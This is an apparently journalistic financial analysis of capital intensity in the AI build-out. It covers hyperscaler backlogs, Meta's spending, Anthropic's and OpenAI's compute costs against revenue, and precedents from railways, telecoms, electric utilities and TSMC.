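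AWS's backlog more than doubled in a year, according to 龙. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports that the company's backlog rose by 73%. But Microsoft's new commercial orders fell 12% from a year earlier, mainly because the earlier quarter included one very large Azure contract.

The value of those contracts depends on the customers' ability to pay. Anthropic's purchase commitments to these three companies and SpaceXAI total at least $389.9 billion, equal to about a fifth of the combined backlog of $1.82 trillion. OpenAI has also committed to large purchases. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

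Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centers and power equipment, Rijo reports. If the tenants of those data centers can't pay, Alphabet may have to. These promises aren't capital expenditure, so capital intensity doesn't reflect the risk.

For now, the sellers' main problem is a shortage of capacity. Hood said customers wanted more computing capacity than Microsoft had. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers took the capacity almost as soon as it was ready.

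### Meta has no cloud customers to pay for its chips

Meta spends a larger share of its revenue on capital than the other three, but it has no comparable cloud business. In the third quarter, advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

By the same rough test, Meta did better than the cloud businesses. Its revenue rose by $13.4 billion from a year earlier, or $53 billion at a yearly rate, which is 74 cents for each dollar of its 2025 capital expenditure. Daily users of its apps rose by only 3%, so most of the growth came from earning more per user. AI that chooses better posts and advertisements probably contributed.

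But Meta's advertising revenue was growing long before it built AI data centers on this scale. If half of the latest increase would have happened anyway, the spending added 37 cents of revenue per dollar, about the same as at Microsoft. Outsiders can't test that assumption, whereas a cloud company can point to customers who signed contracts to use its machines.

Meta's costs are rising faster than its sales. Meta (2026) reports that its operating margin, the share of revenue left after all operating expenses, fell from 40% to 20% in a year. Most of the drop came from a $9.9 billion legal settlement, without which the margin would have been 35%.

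Meta expects revenue of $73–76 billion in the fourth quarter, and its 2026 spending plan leaves $49–59 billion for that quarter, which would raise its capital intensity to between 65% and 81%. Meta was also among the companies that signed new agreements with AWS in the third quarter, so its own data centers don't supply all the computing it wants.

None of this threatens Meta's survival in the near term. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) points out that the company has over $82 billion in cash and securities. Meta also plans a new class of nonvoting shares, which would let it raise more money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control but would leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

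### Has the business model changed for good?

Many investors think AI has done lasting damage to companies that once grew large while spending little. Jim Morrow, a fund manager, called big technology the market's most capital-intensive sector and described the shift as "a radical change" (Advisor Perspectives). Meta's shares fell 7% after its results, Amazon's also fell 7%, and Alphabet's fell more than 11%.

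One concern is how long the companies can fund this spending. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a forecast by Jim Fontanelli of the research firm Arete that the four companies would spend $1.8 trillion on capital through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate. The spending forecast already looks low. The companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027, which would bring the total close to $1.8 trillion a year early.

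Investors also worry about the older businesses that provide the cash. Growth in Google Search slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Alphabet said part of the slowdown came from AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of search, which earns less from advertising. David Wagner, a fund manager quoted by Gerut, argued that Google Cloud had performed well and that the problem was "everything else."

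If AI weakens Search while Google Cloud grows, Alphabet will be replacing revenue that needs little capital with revenue that needs a lot. Its capital intensity would rise even if both businesses were well run. This is the most convincing version of the pessimistic case because it doesn't depend on the new data centers going unused, but a single quarter of slower growth is weak evidence for it.

The share prices are weak evidence about the long run. Luke Lango, another analyst quoted by Gerut, thought Alphabet's problem was paying for its data centers, not finding customers for them. The growth of Google Cloud and its backlog support that view.

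Jassy, by contrast, told investors that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, and that spreading the spending over 25 years might have been more convenient but was not an option. "We can fund this plan," he said. On this view, Amazon is buying in a few years what it would otherwise have bought over decades, so its capital intensity today is little guide to its capital intensity in the future.

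Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. He argues that companies that run AI on AWS also buy more ordinary computing, storage and networking there, which adds to AWS's growth.

The latest results are consistent with this. AWS's growth has sped up for six quarters in a row. In a year, its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion and its operating margin from about 35% to 39%, even though depreciation was rising. If competition were already driving prices down to marginal cost, as Cahn's comparison with airlines predicts, the margin should have fallen.

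The margin may overstate profitability, however, because chips are scarce and much of the depreciation is still to come. Amazon also shares some of its cost advantages with customers. Those who used chips Amazon designed saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter, according to 龙. These savings attract business but don't directly increase revenue per dollar of capital.

### What each view implies for 2030

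By the growth formula, AWS needs about $1.50 of capital per dollar of revenue (k), given its current capital intensity of 111%, growth of 40% a year, depreciation of 20% a year and a lag of one year. Jassy's remark that servers pay for themselves in just under three years implied about the same k.

AWS's revenue is now running at $184 billion a year. Two years of 40% growth would take it to about $361 billion in late 2028. From there, it would need to keep growing by 40% a year to reach $1 trillion by 2031, or by about 14% a year to reach it by 2036.

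For the pessimistic case, suppose that growth slows to 10%, price competition raises k to 2, and chips last only three years. Those are not any investor's published assumptions, but they put numbers on the fears about prices and replacement. The results for 2030 are:

| Case | Yearly growth | k | d | Capital intensity in 2030 | If growth then stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion by 2031 | 40% | 1.5 | 0.20 | 113% | 30% |
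| $1 trillion by 2036 | 14% | 1.5 | 0.20 | 56% | 30% |
| $1 trillion by 2036, with cheaper computing | 14% | 1.0 | 0.20 | 37% | 20% |
| Lasting damage | 10% | 2.0 | 0.33 | 94% | 67% |

The first and last cases have similar capital intensity in 2030, but if growth stopped, nearly three quarters of the ratio would disappear in the first case, compared with less than a third in the last. We therefore can't use capital intensity to settle the argument unless we also know how fast revenue is growing.

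The fastest route to $1 trillion would be hard to finance. In late 2030, AWS would have yearly revenue of about $707 billion but would be spending almost $800 billion a year, more than all four companies combined plan to spend in 2026. If AWS kept its operating margin of 39% and depreciation were another 21% of revenue, operations would bring in 60% of revenue in cash before tax, leaving AWS short by about $375 billion a year. Amazon's retail businesses, with operating income of $10.3 billion in the latest quarter, could cover only a small part of that shortfall.

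At that rate of growth, AWS would need to reduce k from 1.5 to about 0.8 to pay for itself. Falling costs could reduce k that much only if AWS kept most of the savings instead of passing them on through lower prices. The evidence so far suggests that revenue per dollar of capital has barely changed.

The slower route, $1 trillion by 2036, would be much easier to fund. Capital spending would be 56% of revenue, slightly less than the cash from operations, and with cheaper computing AWS would have plenty left over. Jassy's idea that Amazon is squeezing decades of spending into a few years therefore fits this route better than $1 trillion by 2031. AWS probably can't combine 40% growth with large amounts of free cash flow.

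On the slower route, spending would fall well before 2030. If AWS expects growth to drop to 14% at the start of 2029, it should begin ordering less about a year earlier, and its capital intensity would then fall from 113% to about 69%. Amazon's budget for 2028 will therefore be an early test of Jassy's case. A cut would support his case only if the backlog held up, because it could also mean that customers had stopped signing contracts.

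## Revenue and computing costs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic spent $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). That was 3% of its revenue, the same share as Adobe spent in fiscal 2018. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on renting and running its computers in the same six months, which was 55% of revenue.

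For a company that rents its chips, compute and infrastructure expense is a better measure than capital expenditure, because the rent has to cover the owner's depreciation, running costs and return on capital. Revenue per dollar of compute is revenue divided by this expense. The expense covers both research and customers' requests, so the ratio doesn't depend on how the company divides its computing between them.

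### Seven quarters at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, covers the period up to June 2026. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. The table combines figures from the two filings, as reported by Sacra, EconoTimes, Tully and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Some quarterly figures are calculated from reported growth rates or by subtracting one total from another.

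| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | about 0.68 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 2.08 |
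| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 |

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $2.5 billion and compute expense of $4.4 billion. In the same period of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and compute expense of $18.8 billion. Revenue grew 13-fold while compute expense grew 4.3-fold, so revenue per dollar of compute expense tripled, from $0.58 to $1.77.

Most of the improvement came in the first two quarters of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled each quarter. Strauss and O'Reilly report that the company typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have arranged most of its capacity for spring 2026 before this growth, when its revenue was less than $0.8 billion a quarter. The extra revenue must have come largely from using that capacity more fully, selling more valuable tokens from it, or moving some of it from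 research to serving customers.

The ratio can also give a rough estimate of k, the capital needed per dollar of revenue. In the invented supply chain described earlier, the developer's yearly rent was 35% of the data center's value. At that percentage, Anthropic's k would have fallen from 4.2 in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.7 a year later. The 35% is only illustrative, but any constant percentage would give the same proportional fall.

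### Why the ratio fell in the third quarter

Compute expense rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while revenue rose 47%. Each added dollar of compute came with $1.25 of added revenue, down from $3.14 in the previous quarter.

Anthropic attributes its lower margins mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term commitments, which made up about half of its third-quarter compute expense. According to its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this computing cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts.

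The price difference would explain the whole decline only if Anthropic paid a premium of about 52% for short-term computing. At the second quarter's ratio of 2.08, revenue of $17 billion would have required $8.2 billion of compute expense, $1.7 billion less than Anthropic recorded. The short-term computing would therefore have cost $3.3 billion at long-term prices. Adding back the $600 million of revenue Anthropic lost to price cuts lowers the necessary premium to about 40%.

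A premium of that size is plausible, given how much H100 rents rose during 2026. The estimate assumes that Anthropic used no short-term computing in the second quarter. If it used some, the premium would have to be larger.

If short-term prices were the main cause, much of the decline could be temporary. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure opens. But the new contracts may cost more than the old ones, because Anthropic signed many of them during a shortage.

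Weaker demand may have contributed too. Mowshowitz mentions stronger competition from rival models, along with claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the prospectus doesn't give the number of tokens Anthropic sold or the share of its capacity in use. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from expensive computing and how much from computing that brought in too little revenue.

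The higher costs helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, roughly the same margin as in the second quarter. Anthropic's own adjusted margin, which also excludes stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

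Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is a very poor measure of the cost of AI, because more than $94 billion of it came from a rise in the company's valuation, which increased the recorded value of notes that will turn into shares. Operating cash flow was positive, at $6.6 billion. However, Anthropic earned $2.4 billion of interest in the same period, mostly on money from investors. If all of that interest arrived in cash, it made up more than a third of the operating cash flow.

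### The 85% gross margin

Anthropic's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was about 85%, a figure Palazzolo discusses in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That is almost as high as the 87% that Microsoft and Adobe earned from software, but subtracting all of Anthropic's compute expense from its revenue leaves a margin of 45%.

The two percentages differ because gross margin subtracts only the cost of revenue. For an AI developer, that cost normally includes the computing used to answer paying customers' requests and smaller items such as customer support, but not training and experiments. Developers may also count the cost of serving free users as marketing instead.

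A gross margin of 85% on revenue of $16.3 billion leaves $2.4 billion for the cost of revenue. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion. Even if the cost of revenue consisted entirely of computing, Anthropic must have recorded at least another $6.5 billion of computing elsewhere, presumably most of it as research:

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | 100% |
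| Cost of revenue | $2.4 billion | 15% |
| Other computing, at least | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| Left for staff, marketing and everything else, at most | $7.3 billion | 45% |

Based on the figures in the table, research compute in this period was about $6.5 billion, or somewhat more if the cost of revenue included much besides computing. Some press accounts put it at $9.7 billion, which can't be right because it is more than the filing's total for all compute and infrastructure. The $9.7 billion may be total research and development expense, including researchers' pay.

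Anthropic therefore resembles a software company in the cost of serving customers, but it spends a much larger share of its revenue on developing the product. Microsoft and Adobe spent 16–17% of revenue on all their research and development, while Anthropic spent about 40% on computing for research alone, excluding researchers' pay.

Earlier estimates of Anthropic's gross margin were much lower, partly because they covered an earlier period. Sevilla and colleagues' figure of about 40% was Anthropic's own projection for 2025, when its full-year revenue was $4.6 billion. SemiAnalysis later estimated that the margin on running models had risen from 38% to more than 70%, according to a memo by Galileo Research (2026). This estimate is secondhand, but it is broadly consistent with the prospectus.

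Some estimates may also have counted research computing as a cost of serving customers. Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook (2026) used data on Anthropic's computing to infer a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting all compute expense from that quarter's revenue leaves 52% of it, which is much closer to PitchBook's estimate than 85% is.

A company has some choice in how it divides computing costs between cost of revenue and research. If Anthropic had counted $1 billion of computing as research instead of cost of revenue, its gross margin would have risen by six percentage points, but its total spending and its revenue per dollar of compute would have stayed the same. Outsiders can't easily check the division because many of the same chips can be used for either purpose.

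### Where the improvement came from

The earlier price-based estimate suggested that revenue per dollar of capital was barely changing across the industry. Anthropic's ratio tripled over roughly the same period, so cheaper tokens alone can't explain the increase.

Spreading research over more customers probably explains most of it. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and had revenue of $1.16 billion. Assuming a gross margin of 40%, its computing costs changed as follows:

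| Share of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing to serve customers | 60% | 15% | –45 points |
| Research and other computing | 141% | 40% | –101 points |
| **All computing** | **201%** | **55%** | **–146 points** |

Spending on research computing rose from about $1.6 billion to $6.5 billion, but revenue rose so much faster that research accounted for over two thirds of the total improvement. Software becomes profitable in the same way, when revenue grows faster than development costs.

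The fall in the cost of serving customers is harder to interpret. It could come from more efficient models and chips sitting idle less, or from customers choosing more expensive tokens. Anthropic may also have taken business from its rivals. That gain would not appear in an industry-wide estimate, because the rivals would have lost the same revenue.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also met the condition Amodei described, that the share of a developer's computing used for research must be smaller than its gross margin. Research and other uses took about 73% of Anthropic's computing, and its gross margin was 85%. But the condition covers only computing, and after all its other costs Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million.

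### OpenAI

OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic had almost the same costs in the first nine months of 2026, $34.5 billion, but two and a half times as much revenue.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and one of its investors. Those payments would total around $16–17 billion. If they included the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, about $14 billion went to computing, and OpenAI would have earned about 90 cents in revenue per dollar spent on computing.

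The true ratio was probably lower because OpenAI also rented computing power from other companies, such as CoreWeave. Anthropic's ratio for 2025 was about 0.62, so OpenAI may still have been slightly ahead that year. Anthropic's lead in 2026 is recent.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, described a longer trend in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026). The revenue figures are yearly rates, so the one for 2025 is higher than what OpenAI earned over the whole year:

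| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Revenue, yearly rate | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar presented the close match as evidence that more computing lets OpenAI earn more. That may be true if customers were waiting for capacity, but higher revenue could also have helped OpenAI pay for more computing. Either way, revenue grew only as fast as capacity, which suggests that k hardly changed.

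OpenAI's figure also works out at about $10.5 million of revenue per megawatt. Patel estimated as much as $50 million for Anthropic. These figures may not be directly comparable, because Patel's estimate might cover only the capacity that serves customers, while OpenAI's capacity also trains models and serves a very large number of free users.

Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on computing, about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. OpenAI's revenue grew about threefold a year, roughly in line with its spending.

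The companies' revenue may not be directly comparable either. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays $100 for tokens through such a marketplace, the cloud company keeps $20, and the computing costs the developer $50. The developer receives $80 under either accounting method, but it would report $2.00 of revenue per dollar of compute if it recorded the full $100 and $1.60 if it recorded only its own share.

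OpenAI's prospectus should eventually allow a better comparison. PitchBook reports that OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic, and Parekh expects the listing in 2027.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their research expenses include staff as well as computing, so the ratios below are not equivalent to Anthropic's:

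| | Revenue | Research and development | Research per dollar of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2024 | $31 million | $189 million | $6.20 | 12% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $180 million | $3.40 | 23% |
| Z.ai, 2024 | 312 million yuan | 2.2 billion yuan | 7.0 yuan | 56% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 191 million yuan | 1.6 billion yuan | 8.4 yuan | 50% |

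MiniMax's revenue was growing faster than its research spending, but Z.ai's was not. Revenue growth alone evidently doesn't guarantee that research spending will fall as a share of revenue, because a developer may raise its research budget just as fast. These figures predate Anthropic's sharp improvement, and both companies were tiny compared with Anthropic.

Z.ai mostly sold software that customers ran on their own computers, so the cost of those computers appeared in the customers' accounts. Its higher gross margin therefore didn't mean that its models needed less hardware.

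### How leasing chips changes the measure

Revenue per dollar of compute will become harder to interpret as Anthropic changes how it obtains its chips. The company used to buy mostly computing services, but it increasingly leases equipment directly and has $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip designer Broadcom. Tully reports that Anthropic also plans to buy some chips and install them in data centers that other companies operate.

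Suppose a developer has $180 million of revenue and pays a cloud company $100 million a year for computing. It then switches to a five-year lease on $400 million of equipment, also for $100 million a year. If accountants treat the lease like a purchase, the developer records $80 million of depreciation a year and, on average, $20 million of interest. Interest usually appears separately, below operating profit.

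If the developer's compute expense then includes only the depreciation, revenue per dollar of compute rises from $1.80 to $2.25, even though the developer still pays the same amount for the same computing. The equipment may also be left out of its capital expenditure, because it paid no cash for the machines at the start of the lease. Buying chips outright would raise capital expenditure immediately. To compare Anthropic's results before and after the change, investors will need to know how much cash it pays for computing each year under all these arrangements.

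### Can revenue keep outgrowing compute?

Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that revenue can outgrow computing costs for a while. Even after the decline, its revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter was two and a half times that of a year earlier. But a year earlier Anthropic was spending far more on computing than it earned, and a young company can improve quickly from that position.

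Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were also spending about nine times as much, a net revenue retention of about 900%. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 over the same period, according to Tully. Neither spending per customer nor the number of large customers can keep growing at this rate for many years, because customers' budgets and the number of large companies are limited.

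Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, considers two explanations for the slower growth in the third quarter. Exponential growth may have only paused, or demand for products such as Claude Code may be approaching saturation. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

Sacra's estimates give only weak support for a recovery. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. That is an increase of 23% in about three months, roughly half the growth between the second and third quarters. Such estimates can be imprecise, though, and the fourth-quarter accounts will be a better test.

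Computing costs will rise whatever happens to demand. Of Anthropic's total commitments, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, Sacra reports. If all of it becomes compute expense, computing will cost at least 77% more than at the third quarter's yearly rate. The next table shows how the ratio would depend on revenue growth:

| Revenue growth each quarter | Revenue in the year to September 2027 | Revenue per dollar of committed compute |
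|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68 billion | 0.97 |
| 10% | $87 billion | 1.24 |
| 23% | $117 billion | 1.67 |
| 47% | $195 billion | 2.79 |

If revenue grew 23% per quarter, the ratio of revenue to computing costs would stay close to its latest value of 1.72, so revenue would no longer be growing faster than computing costs. Any computing that Anthropic buys beyond its existing commitments would lower the ratio unless it brought in enough extra revenue.

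Anthropic also had about $5.7 billion of staff, marketing and other expenses in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge. If these stayed at that level, Anthropic would need about $92 billion of revenue over the year to break even after paying for them and the committed computing. Its revenue would have to grow by about 13% a quarter, or more than 60% over the year.

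## What happened to capital intensity in earlier investment booms

AI companies have too few years of accounts to show what happens to capital intensity when a build-out ends. Some older industries spent far less once they had built their networks, while others have kept spending heavily for decades.

### How large the AI boom is

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that the United States is spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. That is about 2.5% of GDP, which he says is already more than the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Companies would have built some of these data centers anyway, so spending above the 2015–2022 trend is a better measure of the boom itself. That extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

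Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects much higher spending in the years ahead. An earlier draft by Van Nieuwerburgh gives the averages for past American booms:

| Boom | Period | Average yearly investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
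| AI, projected | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The AI projection is much less certain than the figures in the other rows. It was 2.8% in the March draft and 3.6% by September, and it assumes that developers will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. As SynMax's satellite counts showed, many announced projects don't open on time.

Furman uses the Federal Reserve's economic model and finds that the boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the rise in share prices is included. The effect is small relative to the spending mainly because about three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports.

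### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's railway boom was larger still for its economy. In 1847 investors put £43.9 million into railways, or 7.3% of GDP. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives yearly figures from which we can calculate capital intensity:

| | 1843 | 1847 | 1850 | 1857 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £4.8 million | £43.9 million | £13.1 million | £9.6 million |
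| Revenue | £4.5 million | £8.4 million | £12.7 million | £23.0 million |
| Capital intensity | 107% | 523% | 103% | 42% |
| Total invested per pound of yearly revenue | £15.00 | £19.90 | £19.40 | £13.70 |
| Miles open | 2,044 | 3,945 | 6,621 | 9,094 |

In the ten years after 1847, railway revenue grew 2.7-fold while yearly investment fell by 78%. Investment took a while to fall because the companies had many half-built lines. Odlyzko explains that shareholders preferred finishing these lines for a small return to abandoning them for nothing.

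The new lines also earned less than the old ones. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level again until 1856. By 1857 each £100 invested in the railways brought in £7.30 of revenue a year. If we assume that running the trains cost half of that, investors earned about 3.7%, when they could have earned about 3% on government bonds without the risk.

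Investors who bought near the peak did much worse. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that fell from £120 to £20. Passengers and businesses gained a national rail network whose embankments and tunnels lasted for generations.

Railway investors in the 1840s had some reason for their optimism. A boom in the 1830s, about half as large, had also ended in a crash, but many of its projects became successful within a few years. Investors who concluded from this that patience would be profitable lost money in the 1840s.

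The railways' capital intensity of 42% was still high, because they needed so much capital for each pound of revenue, about nine times the $1.50 per dollar estimated earlier for AWS. They were not replacing their track every few years. Their annual investment was only about 3% of their total capital, and their network was growing by 4–5% a year.

### American telecoms from 1996 to 2005

American phone and internet companies spent heavily on fiber-optic cable, mobile networks and other equipment in the late 1990s. OECD (2007) figures show how quickly their spending rose and fell:

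| | 1994–1996 average | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $37.8 billion | $113.3 billion | $52.2 billion | $57.2 billion |
| Capital intensity | 22% | 35% | 15% | 16% |

Capital intensity more than halved because the companies cut their spending. Revenue rose by only about 12% between 2000 and 2005.

The companies had badly overestimated demand. According to an article by the Richmond Fed, industry officials claimed that the internet was doubling every 90 days, which would make it 16 times as large after a year. It was actually doubling about once a year, which was not nearly enough to fill all the new networks.

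The slump lasted a long time. A separate series in USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) puts the industry's capital expenditure at $118.1 billion in 2000 and $67.9 billion in 2010. USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) puts it at $89.6 billion in 2024, still below the 2000 figure even before adjusting for inflation.

Fiber lasts for decades, and a company can increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. In 2003 telecom and broadcasting companies recorded $92.5 billion of depreciation, according to FRED's *Corporate capital consumption allowances*, while telecom companies invested $52.2 billion. The comparison is rough because the depreciation figure covers more companies, but it suggests that telecom companies could postpone a lot of replacement.

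Regulation may have made the slump worse. In *Sending the Right Signals*, Hazlett, Bazelon and colleagues (2004) estimate that rules forcing phone companies to share their networks at low prices reduced the industry's investment by more than $20 billion. They wrote the paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and argued for deregulation.

Shareholders bore the losses from this mistake. Hazlett and colleagues calculate that telecom service companies lost 67% of their market value, or $760 billion, between March 2000 and July 2004. Customers got cheap capacity, and internet companies later built large businesses on it.

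### Electric utilities

The capital intensity of American electric utilities also fell as their early networks grew, but it did not stay low. According to US Census Bureau surveys, their plant had cost about $1.1 billion by 1907, $2.2 billion by 1912 and $3.1 billion by 1917. Their yearly revenue in those years was about $176 million, $302 million and $527 million. They therefore added plant worth roughly 90% of their revenue each year between 1907 and 1912, and about 43% over the next five years. These estimates leave out spending on replacements.

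Construction collapsed in the Depression of the early 1930s, then recovered as demand for electricity grew. Today the ratio of capital expenditure to revenue can be about as high as it was in 1912–1917. Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, had capital expenditure of about $12 billion in 2024, or 40% of its revenue of about $30 billion.

Utilities have kept investing heavily even though power stations and transmission lines often last 30–50 years. They need a great deal of capital per dollar of revenue, and for most of the 20th century they also had to keep up with growing demand. More recently they have had to replace old equipment, build cleaner power stations and connect new customers, including data centers.

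Utility shareholders have usually earned a moderate, steady return. State regulators give a utility a local monopoly and set prices that should cover its costs plus a reasonable profit on its capital. A utility can therefore spend 40% of its revenue on capital every year without alarming its investors. AI companies have no such protection, and a competitor with newer chips can take their customers.

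### TSMC

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes chips that other companies design, including most of Nvidia's accelerators. It is the closest precedent for AI among the four, because it is a manufacturer with expensive machines that date quickly. The table uses rounded figures from its yearly results and, for 2026, from TSMC (2026) and the company's call with investors:

| | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Capital intensity |
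|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $8.3 billion | $2.5 billion | 30% |
| 2008 | $10.6 billion | $1.9 billion | 18% |
| 2011 | $14.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 50% |
| 2015 | $26.6 billion | $8.1 billion | 30% |
| 2018 | $34.2 billion | $10.5 billion | 31% |
| 2021 | $56.8 billion | $30.0 billion | 53% |
| 2023 | $69.3 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| 2025 | $122 billion | $41 billion | 33% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $40.2 billion | $15.7 billion | 39% |

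Between 2005 and 2025, TSMC's revenue grew about 15-fold and its capital expenditure about 16-fold, so it was spending about the same share of its revenue on capital at the end of the period as at the start.

Within those 20 years, TSMC's revenue grew faster than its capital spending for several years at a time. From 2011 to 2015, revenue rose by 83% and capital expenditure by only 11%. TSMC had built plants for a new generation of smartphone chips and then received enough orders to fill them. From 2021 to 2025, revenue more than doubled while capital expenditure rose by 36%. TSMC had expanded during the pandemic chip shortage. Revenue dipped in 2023 when makers of phones and computers cut their orders, but then demand for AI chips rose sharply.

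In both periods, TSMC was earning revenue from plants it had already paid for, and customers were moving to newer chips that sold for more. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expected TSMC's growth in 2026 to come mainly from making more chips and using its plants more fully, rather than from higher prices.

Every two or three years, TSMC introduces a new process for making chips with smaller and more efficient parts. Each new process needs new machines, which have become more expensive, so TSMC's capital intensity rose again, from 31% in 2018 to 53% in 2021.

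TSMC's capital intensity may now be rising again. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 29%, with capital expenditure of $9.7 billion and revenue of $33.1 billion (TSMC 2025). Three quarters later it was 39%. S&P Global reports that analysts were raising their forecasts of TSMC's capital spending and lowering their forecasts of its free cash flow.

The growth formula explains why TSMC's capital intensity stays high. Its revenue grew by about 14% a year between 2005 and 2025, so g is 0.134. With the round values used earlier (k = 1, d = 0.20 and a lag of one year), the formula gives a capital intensity of 38%, well within TSMC's range. About 40% of that spending would pay for growth and 60% for replacement. If growth stopped, capital intensity would still be 20%.

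TSMC depreciates most of its machines over five years or less but keeps using many of them much longer. According to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the largest share of revenue, 37%, came from a process that TSMC introduced in 2020, and 26% came from processes that date from before 2018.

Cloud companies hope to use old accelerators in a similar way, but a company that rents an H100 can often move its work to a newer chip much more easily than a TSMC customer can change processes. A carmaker that designed a part for an old process, for example, would have to redesign and retest it before switching to a new one.

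High capital intensity doesn't rule out high profits. TSMC's shareholders, for example, have done very well. In the third quarter of 2025, the company's operating margin was 50.6% and its return on equity, a measure of yearly profit relative to shareholders' capital, was 37.8%.

Capital intensity may even have helped by driving rivals out. GlobalFoundries, an American competitor, stopped developing the most advanced chipmaking processes in 2018 because of the cost. Amodei similarly predicted that high entry costs would leave only three or four AI developers.

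But TSMC is a favorable example because it won its industry. Intel also spent tens of billions of dollars on chip plants, and its manufacturing business lost about $13 billion in 2024. The two companies bought many of the same machines, but Intel fell behind in using them and did not win enough outside customers.

### What happens to the shares of companies that invest heavily

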